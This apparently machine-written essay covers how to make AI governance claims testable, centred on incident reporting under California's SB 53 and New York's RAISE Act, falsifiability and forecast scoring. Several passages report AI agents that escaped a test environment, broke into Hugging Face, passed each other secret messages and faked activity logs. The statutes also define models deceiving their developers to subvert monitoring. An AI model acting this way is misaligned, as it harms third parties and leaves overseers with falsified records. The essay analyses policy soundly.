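# Testable procedures and forecasts in AI governance research: how to write proposals that can be checked

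## What an AI governance proposal claims

AI governance uses laws, standards, company policies and public institutions to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures, companies, universities and campaign groups all propose ways to do this, and their proposals differ in legal force as well as content. A company can be fined for breaking a statute but not for ignoring a voluntary framework, though the framework may describe good practice in far more detail. Much of the recent writing deals with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

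*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI governance proposal as any plan that "seeks to harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" by governing either its development, including inputs such as data and computing power, or its deployment. Such a plan has four parts. *Why govern* is the objective, such as protecting people from catastrophe or promoting innovation. *What to govern* is the area, such as testing procedures or competition between AI companies. *Who governs* covers the actors, and *how to govern* covers the tools they use, from enforcing existing law to licensing models. According to the study, a proposal needs both a goal and means, because without means it is only an aspiration and without a goal it is a prescription with no clear purpose.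 Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of *when*, because the proposals they read rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. That makes the proposals harder to check, since a claim with no date is hard to prove wrong.

### What five proposals take for granted

The parts of a proposal have to fit together, and its assumptions lie in the connections between them. Narayanan and colleagues define an assumption as a condition that must be true for the proposal to work. For example, a plan that relies on outside auditors assumes that competent auditors exist and can get access to the systems. If no such auditors exist, the plan fails, however well written it is. When several rival plans depend on the same assumption, a policymaker can work on making it true before choosing between them.

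The CSET team read five American proposals in this way: OpenAI's October 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk; *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from three civil society groups; *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars; California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024; and a short framework on extreme risks from four US senators. All five assumed that safety and risk-management standards are necessary, that developers, users and government must share information, and that disclosures from companies are useful. Each of three further assumptions appeared in four of the five: that government has the technical staff for jobs such as setting standards, that there is a body of auditors able to examine AI systems, and that developers can turn general guidance into practice. Three assumed a working framework for reporting incidents. Narayanan and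 colleagues add that several of these conditions are not met: for example, auditors often lack independence, and nobody has standardised incident reporting.

The proposals agreed less about techniques. Only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones, assumed that watermarking AI outputs, preventing the theft of models, tracing harms back to an AI system or monitoring the use of computing power would be effective. Narayanan and colleagues fairly describe this as a lack of consensus, but a blank in their tables can mean that a proposal did not mention the assumption, so not every blank is a disagreement. Some differences were explicit, however. Only OpenAI's proposal gave the main oversight role to industry, and only SB 1047 assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely.

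In an appendix, the team sorts assumptions into factual (the state of the world), capacity (what actors are able to do), mechanism (whether techniques work) and normative (how the world should be). The mechanism group is too broad to be useful for checking. It includes both "Officials will receive reports" and "the reports will make people safer", but a clerk can count reports within the year, while the gain in safety might take a decade to show and would need something to compare it with. Two newer instruments are designed to avoid this difficulty. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score what a country's policies provide on paper and do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance or benefit. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, measure how strongly a policy emphasises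 goals such as national security or civil rights, but not whether it would work.

### Five kinds of claim

A single proposal can contain at least five kinds of claim:

- A **value judgement** states what ought to matter, and how much.
- A **forecast** states, usually with a probability, what will happen by a given date.
- A **compliance claim** states that people will follow the procedure.
- A claim about **immediate output** states that following the procedure yields a particular observable product, such as a report on an official's desk.
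- An **effect claim** states that following the procedure changes something compared with not following it.

The compliance claim and the output claim together form a procedural claim that named people can carry out a stated procedure and that it will produce a stated, observable result.

The duty to report serious AI incidents contains all five. California created its version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's version is in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its key definitions, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), follow California's almost word for word.

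Both laws cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training, later fine-tuning included, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
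- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade human control.

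In California, the developer must send the report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. In New York, the developer must send it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records law.

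| Kind of claim | In the reporting duty | Who could check it | When | With what records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgement | Officials ought to know of grave incidents, even at some cost to developers | Nobody by observation; legislators and voters argue it out | At any time | None would settle it |
| Forecast | Frontier models will cause, or come close to causing, catastrophic harm | Anyone, for public harms; state offices, for hidden ones | On the date the forecast sets | News, court and accident records; incident reports |
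| Compliance claim | Developers will report within 15 days or 72 hours | State offices, if a report arrives; investigators or insiders, if none does | From January 2026 (California) and January 2027 (New York) | Company logs showing the date of discovery, beside the date of filing |
| Immediate output | The state will hold a usable account of each serious incident | State offices; legislators, from yearly anonymised summaries | Within weeks of an incident; summaries start in January 2027 (California) and January 2028 (New York) | The reports, and an independent list of known incidents |
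| Effect claim | Incidents will do less harm, or later laws will be better, than without the duty | Researchers with access to the records | After several years | Incident and policy records from cases with and without the duty |

Some of the numbers that look technical are value judgements. The thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars are decisions about how bad an incident must be before officials are entitled to hear of it, and no observation could show those decisions to be mistaken. The same is true of the choices to exclude a fall in a company's share price from property damage and to exempt smaller firms behind the frontier. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the bar exceptionally high for a basic, low-cost requirement. Part of that complaint can be checked, since somebody could find out what a report costs. The rest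 reflects a different weighing of the burden on companies against public knowledge. Carvão and colleagues argue that every method of evaluating policy involves such choices, and that one can only ask for them to be visible and open to challenge.

The California Legislature hardly made a forecast. Its findings record a "concern" that advanced AI systems "could" have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and nothing that happens would contradict that. A forecast that could be proved wrong would have to name an event and a date, for example that loss of control of a frontier model will cause at least one bodily injury before 2029.

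### Compliance and output in practice

Compliance can be easy to check when the document that sets out the commitments is public. Under SB 53, large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards required by the company's own framework (Fortune, 2026). An outsider could make that allegation because the framework was public.

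Incident reports are confidential, and they contain less information than they appear to. Both laws list four items for a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list omits the date the developer discovered the incident, although California's 15-day deadline runs from that date, so an official with a complete report could not tell from those items whether it was late. New York's deadline has a related problem. A company cannot delay it by putting off a formal finding, but someone must then reconstruct when the company knew enough for the deadline to start running.

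If a developer never files a report, nothing in the state office's records shows that one is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more generally that the law has no systematic means of verification and leaves enforcement to press stories, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. The penalties also have a gap, because every frontier developer must report but only the large ones can be fined, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

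A difficult case tested the output claim in its first year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena examined the definition and doubted that the company had to report the incident. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. It was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, and harder still to say that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". On 10 August a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month the research nonprofit METR published an investigation finding that the agents had left each other secret messages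 and faked parts of their activity logs.

That sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, which is that deciding whether an incident qualifies can require the same information the report is supposed to produce. The problem extends beyond California. In criticising a federal proposal that uses the same phrase, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

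It also affects how to read California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027. A count of zero could mean that there were no serious incidents, that the definition was too narrow to catch them, or that developers didn't report them. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The count would not be very informative until someone compared it with a list of incidents known from other sources.

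### Effects, and being right about the wrong thing

Supporters of the duty claim more than one effect. The California Legislature found that timely reports enable government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which implies less harm from a given incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that SB 53 is also meant to generate evidence for later laws. This is meant to ease a dilemma for officials, who may entrench bad rules if they regulate early or leave people exposed if they wait.

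The Hugging Face breach shows why neither claim can rest on a before-and-after comparison. The breach led legislators to hold a hearing and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But the details came from OpenAI's own disclosure and from investigators the company let in, so little of this can be credited to the reporting duty. Comparing California with New York won't work well either, because from January a company covered by both laws must report to New York within 72 hours and will probably have little reason to wait the 15 days California allows.

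The same history shows how a proposal can be right about the future but wrong about the procedure. In 2024 eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Two years later AI agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, which is much closer to what the bill's supporters had feared than to what its critics had expected. The reporting rule that California did adopt, written with such dangers in mind, produced no report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong and that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Events have largely borne out his first claim, which concerns a forecast, but the second concerns a procedure that nobody ever ran. The text of SB 1047 gives the second claim some support, since it would have required reports of incidents that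 merely increased the risk of critical harm, but that doesn't establish that a developer would have filed one.

In the opposite case, every developer reports every qualifying incident within 72 hours for ten years, officials read the reports and act on them, and no catastrophe occurs. The procedure would have worked as claimed, but anyone who had defended it by predicting disaster would appear to have been wrong. Critics would call the reports a waste, supporters would credit them with preventing a catastrophe, and no one could tell from the reports alone which side was right.

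## What would prove a claim wrong

After ten quiet years, the critics and supporters of incident reporting could still disagree because neither side had said beforehand what would prove it wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) thought a scientific theory required that kind of commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the contrast between Einstein and the psychoanalysts impressed him deeply. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very unlikely given the physics of the day, and a measurement in 1919 could have refuted it. Freud's and Adler's theories could explain any behaviour, so no patient's behaviour could refute them. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it, and that people must agree which observations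 those are before they look. He still thought an unscientific theory could be enlightening.

### Which observation contradicts which claim

Whether a claim is falsifiable depends partly on its logical form. "Every frontier developer reports every critical safety incident on time" is a universal statement. One late report contradicts it, but a thousand punctual ones don't prove it. Popper built his account on this asymmetry. He treated a universal law as a prohibition, so a statement that contradicts it must describe a particular case of the prohibited thing, at a specific place and time. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and finding one would contradict it. For California's 15-day deadline, the contradicting statement might be "this company discovered an incident on 3 March and had filed nothing by 19 March". The claim is therefore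 logically falsifiable, even though the reports may omit the discovery date needed to check it.

An existential statement, which claims that something exists, can be proved by a single example but is hard to refute. One competent outside auditor proves that "competent outside auditors exist", but a search that finds none may have missed some. Setting bounds makes such a claim refutable. For example, the claim that at least three firms with no financial tie to a frontier developer will have published an audit of one by the end of 2027 is wrong if fewer than three have done so by then. Warnings of disaster often give no date, so a decade without a disaster doesn't refute them.

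A single outcome cannot contradict a probability unless the probability is 0 or 100 per cent, but many outcomes together can be strong evidence against it. Suppose a regulator claims that each report has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, and only 12 of the first 20 do. If the cases are independent, the chance of a result that bad or worse is about one in 2,400, but eight late reports from one company in one bad month may amount to a single failure. Even a very improbable result does not strictly disprove the claim, so someone has to decide in advance how improbable a result must be for them to reject it. Forecasters who deal with many different events use scoring rules instead.

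A conditional statement such as "if Congress passes a licensing law, thieves will steal fewer models" is wrong only if the law passes and thefts don't fall. If the law never passes, the claim goes untested. Senator Wiener's claim about SB 1047 and the Hugging Face breach will remain untested for the same reason. The word "fewer" is also ambiguous. If it means fewer than before, police records could settle it, but if it means fewer than there would have been without the law, someone has to estimate a number that nobody can observe.

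No observation can contradict a normative statement. Showing that a supporting factual claim is false removes a reason for the statement but does not refute it.

### What a failed test refutes

Even a universal statement rarely meets its contradiction alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to the whole of knowledge. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the background assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the test has this form:

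(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If a predicted observation fails to appear, then the claim being tested or at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet, but there wasn't one, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

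When a prediction fails, it can be reasonable to blame a background assumption, provided the new explanation makes a prediction of its own. Popper complained that the Marxists of his time rescued their failed predictions with additions that served no other purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also accepted that in practice a single contrary observation is never enough to refute a theory, because observers make mistakes and instruments can be inaccurate. Testing has to stop somewhere, and he compared the decision to stop to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and can later overturn.

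The Hugging Face breach produced no report under California's reporting duty. A supporter of the duty can blame its narrow definition of an incident, while a critic can blame the reliance on companies to report themselves. If the definition was at fault, a wider one should bring reports in, whereas if companies are holding back, an inspector who reads their internal logs should find unreported incidents that met even the narrow definition.

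### Reforms as experiments

Popper favoured what he called piecemeal social engineering partly because reformers who change only a few things at once can more easily tell what caused a problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, to aim at a concrete ill such as unemployment, and to keep adjusting the reform in light of its effects. Planners who remake a whole society produce so many unintended consequences that they can't tell which measure caused what. Small reforms are also usually easier to reverse.

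A weakness of this approach is that a long series of sensible adjustments can add up to a bad system. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* cites the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, who blame piecemeal change for the state of American health insurance and want to start again. The Econlib writer is unconvinced by their remedy but accepts their diagnosis. AI law may be heading the same way. Each state can test its own reporting rule, but those tests wouldn't reveal the problems caused by California and New York having different deadlines.

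Popper said little about how to measure the effects of a small reform when other conditions are also changing. The psychologist Campbell (1969) took up that problem in *Reforms as Experiments*, starting with the politics. Politicians advocate reforms as though success were certain, so an honest evaluation can only hurt them, and most prefer vague results. Campbell called such officials "trapped administrators". He contrasted them with "experimental administrators", who commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution. They announce that they will try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if there is no significant improvement. They keep their jobs if Policy A fails, because they were expected to keep trying until something worked.

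Campbell ironically advised trapped administrators to collect testimonials from grateful participants, or to compare the people who finished a programme with those who dropped out. Either method will make even a worthless programme look good. The sponsors of a voluntary AI safety scheme could make their scheme look good in the same way, by comparing the companies that stayed in it with those that left.

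Campbell's main example of a reform was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, the governor ordered severe enforcement, and deaths fell to 284 in 1956. The governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell listed other possible explanations, such as a dry year or wider use of seat belts. Deaths also varied so much from year to year that a drop of 40 looked fairly ordinary. The 1955 record had probably prompted the crackdown, and the year after a record tends to be lower even without any intervention (regression to the mean). But deaths fell every year after the crackdown, and a statistical analysis of the monthly figures found a significant downward shift. Campbell concluded that the crackdown did some good, though at least part of the drop would have happened anyway.

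Legislators who write AI rules after an alarming incident should expect the same thing. If California tightens SB 53 because of the Hugging Face breach and 2027 is calmer, the amendment may explain only part of the change.

Campbell's approach to rival explanations is also the most practical answer to Duhem and Quine. He refused to reject a result over the "mere possibility" of another explanation. A critic had to offer a plausible one, and the researcher then had to check it, for instance in weather records or seat-belt sales. American officials eventually came to accept experiments, including randomised ones. MDRC's *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* dates this change to between 1970 and the early 2000s, and adds that early beliefs about what such experiments needed, such as a small scale, turned out to be wrong.

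### Is the claim definite enough to test?

In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, kept finding federal programmes that nobody could evaluate, often because the people in charge had never settled what the programmes were meant to achieve. They developed evaluability assessment, a short study done before paying for a full evaluation. The assessor finds out whether the managers agree on realistic goals, whether the activities could plausibly lead to those goals, whether anyone can obtain the data at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone intends to use the results. SB 53 would do fairly well on the first two questions, and on the last because legislators will receive a yearly summary, but it would do badly on data. An assessor who read the draft bill with the 15-day deadline in mind could have noticed that the date of discovery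 was missing and suggested the one line needed to add it.

The clairvoyance test, developed in decision analysis by Ronald Howard of Stanford University, is a stricter check on wording. A claim passes if a clairvoyant who can see every future event and read every instrument, but who refuses to interpret anything, could call it true or false without asking what it means.

Many claims that sound precise fail the clairvoyant test. The forecast of a bodily injury from loss of control before 2029 has an event and a date, but the clairvoyant would have to ask whether an agent that follows a careless instruction counts as out of control. The statute's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" has the same defect, because even with a complete record of the Hugging Face breach, the clairvoyant would have to judge whether the phrase applied.

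A claim can pass the test even if ordinary people can't check it because they can't see a company's private files. The test also doesn't apply directly to claims about effects. "SB 53 will reduce harm" compares the real future with one in which the law doesn't exist, and the clairvoyant sees only the real one. Such a claim has to be rewritten as a statement about two observable groups before it can be tested.

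Someone who has a result may still claim too much for it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives policymakers three questions: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? It separates criteria, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from constructs, which they can't, such as intelligence. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65 per cent of the time. A high score largely supports the claim that an AI system can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and very little to a claim about general reasoning.

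The brief deals with claims about what AI systems can do, but Salaudeen and colleagues also intend the method for claims about risk and social impact, and it suits procedures too. For example, a governor who cites 30 incident reports as evidence that Californians are safer is using a count of documents to support a claim about safety.

### Two papers that list their own falsifiers

Some recent writers on AI governance have begun to state what evidence would count against their claims. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that when an AI agent is about to take a consequential action inside a company, that company should make the final decision, not the model's provider. The paper gives four predictions "in falsifiable form", with the evidence that would support or weaken each. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, review 24 sources on AI agents and propose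 a minimum record for every risky action, including who authorised it and which policy applied. They end with four propositions that, in their view, make their synthesis falsifiable.

None of the eight predictions has a date or a numerical threshold. They differ more in what they would have someone measure.

| Source | Prediction, in brief | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Companies with a mix of AI platforms will want governance centred on individual actions | None | None |
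| Wang | Provider authority suits catastrophic risk better than everyday company actions | None | None |
| Wang | Public frameworks will keep giving responsibility to organisations that use AI | Content of new frameworks, with no rule for classifying it | None |
| Wang | Organisations will resist accountability for AI they don't control | None | None |
| Koch and Wellbrock | Benchmark scores that omit how an agent was controlled will be less stable across settings than measures based on action logs | Stability, undefined | Direction only |
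| Koch and Wellbrock | Rules that software can observe and decide in time will benefit more from live enforcement than from instructions in a prompt | "Benefit", undefined | Direction only |
| Koch and Wellbrock | Full records of risky actions will mean cheaper disputes and more complete replays than logs of final outputs alone | Cost of disputes; completeness of replay | Direction only |
| Koch and Wellbrock | Evidence that controls worked will predict robustness better than task success does | Several predictors; robustness undefined | Direction only |

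Wang's third prediction comes closest to a real forecast, since anyone can read new frameworks as governments publish them. It would be weaker if "major" frameworks were to "converge" on exclusive or nearly exclusive authority for providers, but many other outcomes would neither clearly support nor weaken it. For example, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on developers without giving them the final say over what their customers do, and it is unclear which way a dozen more laws of that kind would count. The fourth prediction would be weaker if companies were content to leave authority with providers "permanently", which nobody could observe by any date. Wang acknowledges that the paper's closeness to the system it favours could bias its reading of the evidence, and vague falsifiers make such a bias harder to catch.

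Koch and Wellbrock do better because each of their propositions compares two things. A missing date also matters less here, since a researcher could run the comparison at any time, though the study would need a fixed length. Their third proposition, which compares deployments that keep a full record with those that log only final outputs, is the strongest, but the half about how complete replays are is close to true by definition. The full record includes a snapshot of the system before the action and a link to its trace, both of which a replay needs, so deployments that keep it will almost inevitably have more complete replays. The half about the cost of disputes could turn out to be false. The same paper contains a good test for rules, part of which is whether a rule is "crisp enough" for a machine to apply, but the word "benefit" in the second proposition would not pass that test.

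Adding a falsifier to a proposal is easier than designing a good test, and research proposals written by AI provide some evidence for this. In *What Proves You Wrong*, a separate group, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), had four language models write 800 proposals, each with a smallest sufficient test, a decisive measure and a result that would prove the idea wrong. In an audit of 180 pairwise judgements, falsifiability distinguished the two proposals in only 33. The small size and feasibility of the test distinguished them best. The group also accepts a falsifier without numbers if the measure, the comparison and the contrary observation are clear. By that standard, the claim about the cost of disputes nearly qualifies, and none of Wang's four claims does.

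### Is every proposal a forecast?

One objection to distinguishing procedures from forecasts is that anyone who proposes a procedure also predicts that it will work. The legislators who passed SB 53 expected reports to arrive, which is a forecast, and it seems arbitrary to treat it differently from a forecast about AI.

The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* discusses the same puzzle in Popper, who condemned predictions about the course of history but demanded predictions from science. It answers that a scientific prediction has the form "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B, while a historical prophecy has the form "A will happen".

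That is correct but incomplete, because logical form alone can't fully separate procedural claims from forecasts, as Popper knew. A conditional claim becomes an unconditional prediction once its condition is met. A doctor who knows that scarlet fever produces a rash, and who diagnoses scarlet fever, can predict that the patient will have a rash. Similarly, "if the law requires reports, developers will file them" became "developers will file reports" on the day SB 53 took effect. The objector is right that a procedural claim contains a forecast.

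A claim about a reporting procedure is easier to test than a forecast of catastrophe. People can check a claim about the 15-day deadline within weeks of an incident, while a forecast of catastrophe may not be testable until everyone who relied on it has left office. Each new incident also provides another test of the deadline, whereas AI reaches a given level of ability for the first time only once. Because officials control part of the procedure, they can add a question to the form, run a drill in which developers report an invented incident, or try a new form on half the developers while the rest keep the old one. They can't run drills or controlled comparisons for the next ten years of AI development.

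Popper thought long-range forecasts worked only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", such as the solar system, and the AI industry is none of these. He also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery would require having already made it. This argument seems to prove less than he wanted, since a forecaster can estimate the probability of a discovery without knowing what it will contain.

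None of this makes procedural claims more likely to be true. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, observed that even economists couldn't predict the effects of alternative policies with nearly the precision of an engineer building a dam. Their predictions had the recommended form, "if you do B, A will follow", but were often poor. A short, repeatable test reveals such errors while there is still time to change the procedure.

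Some claims are hard to classify as either procedural claims or forecasts. "There is an 80 per cent chance that developers will meet New York's deadline in 2027" is both a compliance claim and a forecast. A forecast can also change the outcome it describes, as when a published warning about a dangerous model leads a company to delay its release. An effect claim about a rare catastrophe, such as "Licensing will prevent a disaster", has the form of a procedural claim. But it has a horizon of decades, almost no repetition and no obvious comparison, so in practice it is about as hard to check as a prophecy.

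Some procedures contain an implicit forecast. The computing threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is based on the forecast that the dangerous models will be above it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, every covered company could report every incident on time while the incidents that matter happen at companies the laws don't cover.

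## Forecasts of AI outcomes and how they are scored

Nobody can score the forecast implicit in SB 53's computing threshold, because the legislators gave it neither a probability nor a date. Forecasters who want their forecasts scored need to state both and define in advance what counts as the event.

### Deciding whether the event happened

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Consider the forecast that California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, will show at least one critical safety incident. Cal OES might publish the summary late, or count the reports it received without stating how many met the legal definition. Good criteria cover such cases in advance. The question could resolve "yes" if a summary published by 31 March 2027 states that at least one incident qualified, resolve "no" if that summary states that none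 did, and be voided in every other case. Without the last rule, a forecaster who expected no incidents might get credit merely because the summary was late.

Some events are so hard to define that question writers name a judge to decide whether they have happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a review by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that expert forecasters put the chance at 9 per cent and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, put it at 1 per cent. The question will be easy to resolve, but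 forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as progress in AI.

### Calibration and scores

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a probability of *p* per cent happen about *p* per cent of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a set can fail although no single forecast in it is refuted. A forecaster who gives each of 20 events a 90 per cent chance and sees only 12 happen is in the same position as the regulator who promised punctual reports. If the events are independent, the chance that 12 or fewer happen is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 12, of

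C(20, *k*) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events out of 20. That comes to about 0.04 per cent, so it is reasonable to conclude that the forecaster was overconfident.

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number, so that readers can compare forecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It appears below with its sign reversed, so that lower is better for both scores.

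| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log penalty, event happens | Log penalty, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The forecaster with 12 hits out of 20 has an average Brier score of (12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Some researchers, including Himmelstein (2021), add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite log penalty, which no later forecast can offset.

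Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If you believe an event has a 70 per cent chance and report 70, your expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you exaggerate and report 90, it rises to 0.25. A rule that used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because reporting 100 would give an expected penalty of 0.30 and reporting 70 would give 0.42.

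Good calibration alone isn't very useful, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 12 of 20 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 60 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A second forecaster gave ten of the events a 90 per cent chance, and nine happened, and gave the other ten a 30 per cent chance, and three happened. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.15.

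Large forecasting platforms are well calibrated on average. Researchers at Tel Aviv University examined about a million resolved questions on three prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus. They report in their abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), that events given a probability of *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time, though with systematic errors in some important areas. Avi Blizovsky (2026) writes on the Israeli science site Hayadan that the platforms overestimated probabilities on military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them on elections. An average over all subjects can hide such errors, so a legislator would want the record on questions similar to the one at hand.

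It also takes many questions to tell good forecasters apart. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is too small, given the variation between questions, to be evidence of a real difference. A year earlier they had won by a statistically significant margin of about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds.

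### The record on AI progress

Most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Some of the inaccurate forecasts were Todd's own, as he had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025.

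| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
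| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem of the order of a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

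Todd had put the chance of that last event by December 2027 at 7 per cent. A confirmed solution wouldn't refute him, since events with a 7 per cent chance do happen, but it would give his forecast a Brier score of 0.86. He attributes his earlier errors largely to often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the faster progress of 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would last, but it did.

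There are two reasons to discount this record a little. First, Todd graded the forecasts in October, though most fall due in December. A test score that has already passed a forecast shows that the forecast was too low, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high. Second, the misses are not independent, since one unexpectedly fast trend probably caused most of them. Neither reason comes close to explaining a gap between 32 and 94 per cent.

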